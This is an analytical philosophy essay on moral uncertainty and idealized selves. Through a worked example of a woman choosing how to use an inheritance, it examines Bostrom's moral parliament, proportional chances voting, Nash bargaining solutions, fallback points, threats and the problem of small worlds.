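Commitment has difficulties of its own. If nothing makes the Carer's values right, choosing them may seem no better than tossing a coin. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out account of the difference, but he points out that someone who makes such a choice isn't left indifferent between the alternatives, unlike someone who picks one of two identical tins. Gloor thinks that convictions are only partly voluntary. When people see their options clearly, some find that they have a strong view and others don't. If Ana is still torn, she may not be able to commit just by deciding to. Gloor also thinks it is wise to stay open while one understands the options poorly, and Ana might be in that position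 if she has never worked in a hospital or a library.

She might also be wrong that there is nothing to discover. Let q be her credence that one of the three versions is right after all, with the probabilities she started with. We can leave the Project aside and assume that a point means the same whether she discovers her values or chooses them. If she has committed herself to the Carer's values, Care is worth 10 if there is nothing to discover and an expected 5 if there is. College is worth 8 in the first case and an expected 7.2 in the second. Care is then better when 10(1 − q) + 5q is greater than 8(1 − q) + 7.2q, or when q is below about 0.48. Above that, she should choose College, however firmly she has committed herself to nursing.

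## A parliament of idealized versions

If Ana follows a single version, she can choose College only if that version ranks it first. A moral parliament could choose College even if no version ranks it first, because its delegates can compromise. Nick Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea for people who don't know which moral theory is true, in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the person does what the delegates decide after bargaining and voting.

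Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, but the utilitarians can trade their influence there for support on the few issues they care about most. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live completely selfishly. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that was not exactly correct, and he left much open, including how the bargaining would work.

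### Seating versions of one person

Muehlhauser and Williamson filled the parliament with simulated versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. They asked how far this would answer four objections that Sobel raised in 1994. The first was "too many voices", and voting and trading at least give the voices a way to reach a decision. The second and third were that the advisor in the amnesia model might misjudge the lives she remembers, or might go mad. Each member of the parliament lives only one life, so neither problem arises.

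However, Sobel also thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them. If so, no member can compare her own life with all the others. The Carer's score of 0 for Library may just reflect that she has never spent ten years in an archive. Bargaining won't correct such a mistake, because delegates bargain using the scores they arrive with. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that this might rule out the parliament as a definition of what is good for someone, though perhaps not as a way of discovering it.

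Sobel's fourth objection is that an advisor who has known something close to perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. She might see that person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. Death may sometimes be good for someone, but here the advisor would be judging by contrast with her own condition. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that this objection probably still holds. If every member of the parliament has the same bias, a vote won't remove it.

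In a comment on their article, Yudkowsky attributed the bias to people's tendency to evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from their present position. A loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases, and experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences. Any idealization that makes someone's preferences consistent therefore has to replace these judgements with evaluations of the outcomes themselves. An advisor with consistent preferences and an accurate model of the actual person would no longer see that person's life as a terrible loss. This answers the charge of bias well, but a perfectly consistent advisor could still have a very high standard for a life worth living.

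Yudkowsky also doubted that living a life makes someone the best judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want his idealized self to give him heroin for that reason. He thought the only limit on the number of voices was how many the available computers could model, and he called Bostrom's parliament the best proposal so far for combining them.

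### Votes as chances

In an ordinary parliament, a version with 51 delegates out of 100 could impose her first choice without negotiating. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord recommend proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

Ana's parliament has 50 delegates for the Carer, 40 for the Scholar and 10 for the Stranger. If the delegates make no deals, Care has a 50% chance of winning, Library 40% and the Project 10%, so the Carer expects 5 points and the Scholar 4. If the Carer's and Scholar's delegates agree to vote for College, it has a 90% chance of winning, and the Carer and the Scholar each expect 7.2 points. The Project still has a 10% chance, so the Stranger is no worse off.

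Each delegate compares only her own scores, so the deal doesn't require an exchange rate between versions. Suppose the Carer and the Scholar scored College at 6 instead of 8. Even leaving the Project aside, MEC would then favour College only if one of the Scholar's points were worth between about 0.83 and 1.9 of the Carer's. The two delegates would agree on College whatever the exchange rate, because 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 is more than either expects without a deal.

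Newberry and Ord see this readiness to compromise as an advantage of the parliament. They suggest that it could choose options that are fairly acceptable on every theory, including some that MEC would never choose. But their voting rule limits how far the parliament will compromise. If both versions scored College at only 4, a deal would give each of them 3.6, which is less than they would get from their separate chances of Care and Library. MEC wouldn't choose College in that case either, at any exchange rate.

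Ana doesn't have to draw lots. In Bostrom's sketch, which Newberry and Ord follow here, the delegates believe that an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, but the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. The false belief gives even a majority a reason to bargain, and Ana then chooses College for certain. Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

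The trick can fail when the versions see no acceptable compromise. Suppose Ana divides a credence of 0.9 equally among ten versions who want ten different things and are all horrified by the Project. They think the Stranger has a 10% chance whatever they do, so each casts her 9 votes for her own favourite. The Project then wins with 10 votes, although 90 of the 100 delegates detest it. If the ten had known the real rule, any two of them could have combined their votes to defeat it.

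Splitting one version into several that vote the same way doesn't change the result. Two Carers with 25 delegates each cast the same 50 votes as one Carer with 50, so the parliament avoids much of the trouble that counting versions causes for My Favourite Theory.

The voting rule also doesn't determine which deal the delegates will make. The Carer could insist that 40 of the 90 votes go to Care and only 50 to College. She would then expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, while the Scholar would expect 0.5 × 8 = 4, the same as she had without a deal. The Scholar could likewise insist on a split that favors her. We need a theory of bargaining to predict where they would settle.

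### Nash's formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from what each party gets if the talks fail, which economists call the disagreement point. A party's gain from a deal is her expected score minus her score at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of gains. For a given total, the product is larger when the gains are more even. As Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, two gains of 4 multiply to 16, whereas gains of 2 and 6 multiply to only 12.

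Nash proved that no other solution meets four conditions:

- Changing the units or zero point of a party's scores makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Parties with identical scores and fallbacks do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the third condition for moral uncertainty. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the credence in it, so that more probable theories count for more. We can do the same with Ana's versions, using the lottery without deals as the fallback. The fallback scores are 5 for the Carer, 4 for the Scholar and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for the Stranger.

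The parties may agree on a lottery. Let x be the chance of College and 1 − x the chance of the Project. The gains are:

- Carer: 8x − 5
- Scholar: 8x − 4
- Stranger: 1,000(1 − x) − 100 = 1,000(0.9 − x)

We therefore need the x that maximizes

(8x − 5)^0.5 × (8x − 4)^0.4 × [1,000(0.9 − x)]^0.1

The same x maximizes the logarithm of this product, which is easier to work with. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

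4/(8x − 5) + 3.2/(8x − 4) = 0.1/(0.9 − x)

which simplifies to 64x² − 91.04x + 30.8 = 0. The solutions are about 0.868 and 0.554. The second would leave the Carer with 4.4 points, less than her fallback, so the answer is the first: a chance of about 87% for College and 13% for the Project. Moving some of College's chance to Care or Library would only lower the product.

The Stranger's score of 1,000 for the Project doesn't affect which x is best, because it multiplies the product by 1,000^0.1, or about 2, for every value of x. The best x would be the same if she scored the Project at 1 or at a billion. Changing the Carer's or the Scholar's units would also multiply every product by a constant.

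Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Unlike in MEC, each extra point counts for less the more a version has already gained, so the formula favours options that give every version something.

The Stranger does better here than under the first deal, which gave the Project 10%, because the formula requires everyone's consent. At 10% she gains nothing over her fallback, so the product is 0. But the Carer and the Scholar didn't need her consent to pool their votes. If we treat their deal as the new fallback, nobody can gain without someone else losing, so the Project stays at 10%.

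Requiring everyone's consent can also make the formula fail. Greaves's slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, list as an open problem the case where someone has a little credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. Suppose Ana has a 1% credence in a fourth version, who no longer minds what anyone does with the money. This version never gains anything, so every product is 0 and the formula can't rank the options. Ana could leave her out of the parliament. But if the fourth version had even a slight preference for the Project, she would have to stay, and she would bargain as hard as a zealot with the same credence, because the formula ignores units.

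### Fallbacks and threats

The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. In real negotiations this is usually a matter of fact, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so we have to choose a fallback that makes the method work well. They mention the lottery without deals, each theory's worst possible score, and whatever would happen if the person did nothing.

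| Fallback | Power of each version | College | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery without deals | Its credence | 87% | 13% |
| Each version's worst score | Its credence | 90% | 10% |
| Lottery without deals | Equal | 79% | 21% |

The last row uses Nash's original formula, which raises every gain to the same power. Kaczmarek and colleagues use this form and regard the difference as unimportant for their purposes. Under this formula, the Project's chance in Ana's case rises from 13% to 21%. The formula also brings back the problem of counting versions. If the Carer split into two identical versions, College's chance would rise from 79% to 82%. With credences as powers it would stay at 87%, because multiplying two equal gains, each raised to the power of 0.25, gives one gain raised to the power of 0.5.

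Using the result of doing nothing as the fallback can influence the parliament's choice even more. Suppose that, under the will, the money pays for nursing if Ana fails to decide. The Carer then scores 10 without a deal and can refuse every alternative. The parliament therefore has to choose Care, so what Ana should do depends on how a lawyer drafted the will.

A bad enough fallback can let an improbable version win outright. Suppose only the Carer, at 99%, and the Stranger, at 1%, are bargaining over College and the Project. If they fail to agree, the money goes to turning the town's hospice into a car park, which the Carer now scores at −1,000 and the Stranger at 0. The Carer has so much to lose from disagreement that the formula gives the Project a 100% chance. If the fallback were the lottery without deals, the Project would get only 1%. Because of cases like this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt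 describe the approach as somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC, but not immune.

Delegates could also try to make the fallback worse. In the original parliament, the Carer scores the car park at −90. Suppose the Stranger says that her 10 delegates will vote for it unless the Carer's 50 vote for the Project. If the Stranger carried out the threat, the Carer's expected score would be 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 90 = −1.8. Giving in can't leave the Carer with less than 0, so she should give in if she believes the threat. The Project's chance then rises from 10% to 60%, and the Stranger never has to vote for the car park, which she doesn't want.

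Ana can prevent this by fixing the fallback at what would happen if each version voted sincerely for her own favourite. Newberry and Ord similarly suggest stipulating away the incentives that most voting systems give people to misrepresent their preferences. Ana can legitimately do this because she is designing the parliament and has no obligation to accommodate blackmail. But each stipulation makes the result depend more on her idea of fair bargaining and less on what her versions would actually do if they met.

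### Who gets a seat

Bargaining gives little protection against the "vote by the mad" that Muehlhauser and Williamson feared. If 90 of 100 delegates want Ana to burn the money and will accept nothing else, the other ten have almost nothing to offer them.

Ana could allocate seats according to her credence that she should heed each version, rather than how often that version turns up. A deranged version would then have few seats or none, however many paths led to it. But Ana needs a test for derangement that doesn't exclude everyone she finds strange. The Stranger would fail most tests the present Ana could devise, and so might a version who had discovered something important.

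One reader of Muehlhauser and Williamson's article suggested that the actual person should set the criteria in advance, such as happiness, length of life and influence on the world, and then choose among the ten lives that score best. Another replied that if the actual person were on a drug that made drinking bleach seem like a great idea, we would want the advisors to use criteria that this person rejected. Both have a point, because Ana needs her present standards to exclude mad versions of herself, but those standards can also exclude the versions whose advice would be most useful.

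The members might also vote on who belongs. With 90 delegates between them, the Carer and the Scholar could agree that Ana should never consult the Stranger again. Ana could forbid such votes, but she would need a reason for protecting the Stranger that didn't come from the parliament.

If the simulations were detailed enough, we would also have to ask what we owed the simulated people. Muehlhauser and Williamson raise this question for an AI that might run such simulations. Ana only has to imagine her versions, although they will presumably be less accurate than simulated ones.

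### One decision or many

In Bostrom's example, the utilitarians got what they wanted by trading across issues. Suppose Ana faces eleven decisions like the one about her inheritance, each with a compromise the Carer and the Scholar score at 8. The Stranger cares intensely about the Project and only slightly about the other ten decisions, where her delegates would vote for options the other two score at 0. If the parliament takes each decision separately, the Carer and the Scholar each expect 11 × 7.2 = 79.2 points. If the Stranger gives them her votes on the other ten decisions in exchange for the Project, they each get 10 × 8 = 80. All three gain, and the Stranger is certain to get the Project even though she has only a tenth of the delegates.

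This isn't fanaticism, because the Stranger gives up influence over other decisions in return and wouldn't get a better deal by multiplying all her scores by a thousand. But it means what happens to the inheritance depends on whether Ana puts one decision or eleven before the parliament.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian score, and the second is the common-sense score.

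| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash formula recommends tossing a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. If she treats them as a single choice, a trade between the theories is possible. She follows the common-sense theory on killing and the utilitarian one on the money, which scores 9 under each.

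Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in how much a parliament should decide at once. If it takes small decisions separately, it can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Settling a whole life at once avoids this, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. They recommend using common sense about when to convene it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite rule, that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, so she should let the two die and fund work on extinction risk. She can't decide on a plan for the rest of her life, so she needn't consult her parliament about one. This gives the right answer for Jenny, but people differ in how far ahead they can plan. If Ana can think through eleven decisions at once, the Stranger gets the Project, but someone with the same idealized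 versions and a worse memory would endow College.

Even with a rule about what to group together, separate choices can conflict. When there are only two options, delegates have nothing to trade, so the larger side wins. The three theories whose rankings produced a cycle under normalization would therefore produce one in a parliament too. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, though they also think it is nearly unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism.

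Deals that extend over time raise a different problem. Suppose the Stranger gives up her votes on the ten smaller decisions first, and Ana's credence in her then falls from 0.1 to 0.01 before the inheritance comes up. If the seats stand for credences, a promise to a version she no longer believes in gives Ana little reason to pay for the Project. If the seats are shares of influence, the Stranger has kept her side of the bargain and can fairly complain if Ana doesn't pay. But if Ana honoured all such promises, she could spend her old age carrying out the wishes of versions she had stopped trusting decades earlier, at thirty.

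### Acting on a lottery

Taken literally, Nash's formula requires Ana to give the Project a 13% chance. If the fallback is the lottery without deals, she can't even choose College for certain, because the Stranger would then score 0 instead of 100. If the Project were drawn, Ana would have to spend everything on it while still 90% confident that she shouldn't heed the Stranger, the only version who wants it.

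Economists have stated the objection in general terms. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) starts from the condition that a rational decision maker randomizes between outcomes only if she is indifferent between them. Nash's solution violates this condition because it can select a coin toss between two outcomes without selecting either outcome. A prominent alternative that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 violates it too. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also finds that neither solution is consistent with rationality.

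Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar criticism with an example about charity. James is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or on animal welfare, and many people in his position want to divide the money. If, on each theory, every pound given to its cause is equally valuable, dividing the money can score highest under Nash's formula. But tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum scores just as high. Few people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss, so the formula doesn't really capture why a compromise attracts them.

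A lottery makes more sense between people. If two sisters both want an heirloom they can't share, tossing a coin gives each a fair chance. Ana's versions could have a similar claim if her weights are shares of influence. If the weights are credences, she learns nothing from a draw about which version to heed, and she takes on a 13% chance of the Project for no benefit she could name.

Ana can avoid the draw by taking the most likely result, as Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest. College is the most likely whether its chance is 79%, 87% or 90%, so she doesn't have to decide which form of the formula is best. But this also means that the few extra percentage points the Stranger bargained for don't change the result.

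Removing the lottery doesn't help when there are only two options. In an example from Greaves's slides, someone is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than refraining, and has a 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably recommend refraining. The Nash formula, with the lottery without deals as the fallback, recommends eating meat with a probability of 90%. If the most likely result is chosen instead of running the lottery, the recommendation is to eat meat. A parliament can respond to how much an issue matters to a theory compared with other issues, but here there is no other issue to trade.

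In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of MEC, mainly because of these lotteries and the problem of small worlds. In their 2024 version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. Taking the most likely result resolves the objection to randomizing. The problem of small worlds is harder to dismiss, because Ana's answer changes with the number of decisions she can hold in mind.

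### Why credence should buy power

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) gives each moral theory's representative a share of the person's resources in proportion to the credence in that theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a later form of this view, which starts from the same division. In a real parliament, a party with a tenth of the seats represents roughly a tenth of the voters, each of whom has a claim to be heard. But a credence of 0.1 in the Stranger isn't a share of people whom she represents. If one version is right, it has all the authority, and Ana just doesn't know which one it is.

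If credence should give a version power, there is a reason to make that power proportional. Suppose Ana instead squared her credences, which would give the Stranger about 2% of the delegates and the Carer about 60%. A version with no credence would still have no power, and a version she was certain of would have all of it. But if the Carer then split into two identical versions at 0.25 each, their squares would add up to 0.125 instead of 0.25, and her side would lose power for no reason. Proportional seats avoid this problem. They still leave open why a version that is probably wrong should have any power over Ana's money, rather than just being a possibility she considers.

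A reader of Muehlhauser and Williamson's article raised a related doubt. Nobody thinks voting solves the problem of comparing different people's well-being, so the reader asked why it should solve the problem within one person. Voting solves neither problem. A parliament can set a tax without finding out whether it hurts one citizen more than it helps another, and Ana's parliament can choose College without finding out whether Library matters more to the Scholar than Care does to the Carer. A vote is enough if Ana only wants a decision. If she wants to know which option is best for her, the vote doesn't answer Sobel's question about comparing the voices.

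Voting among people also has a justification that Ana's parliament mostly lacks. Citizens have to live with the result, so it is fair to give them a say, even when they are probably mistaken. The Carer and the Stranger are hypothetical, so only Ana has to live with the decision. She might still want a version to get something if it represents things she cares about now, such as her sick relatives or her studies. That is a reason to give delegates to the Carer and the Scholar, but not to the Stranger, whose concerns she can't recognize as her own.
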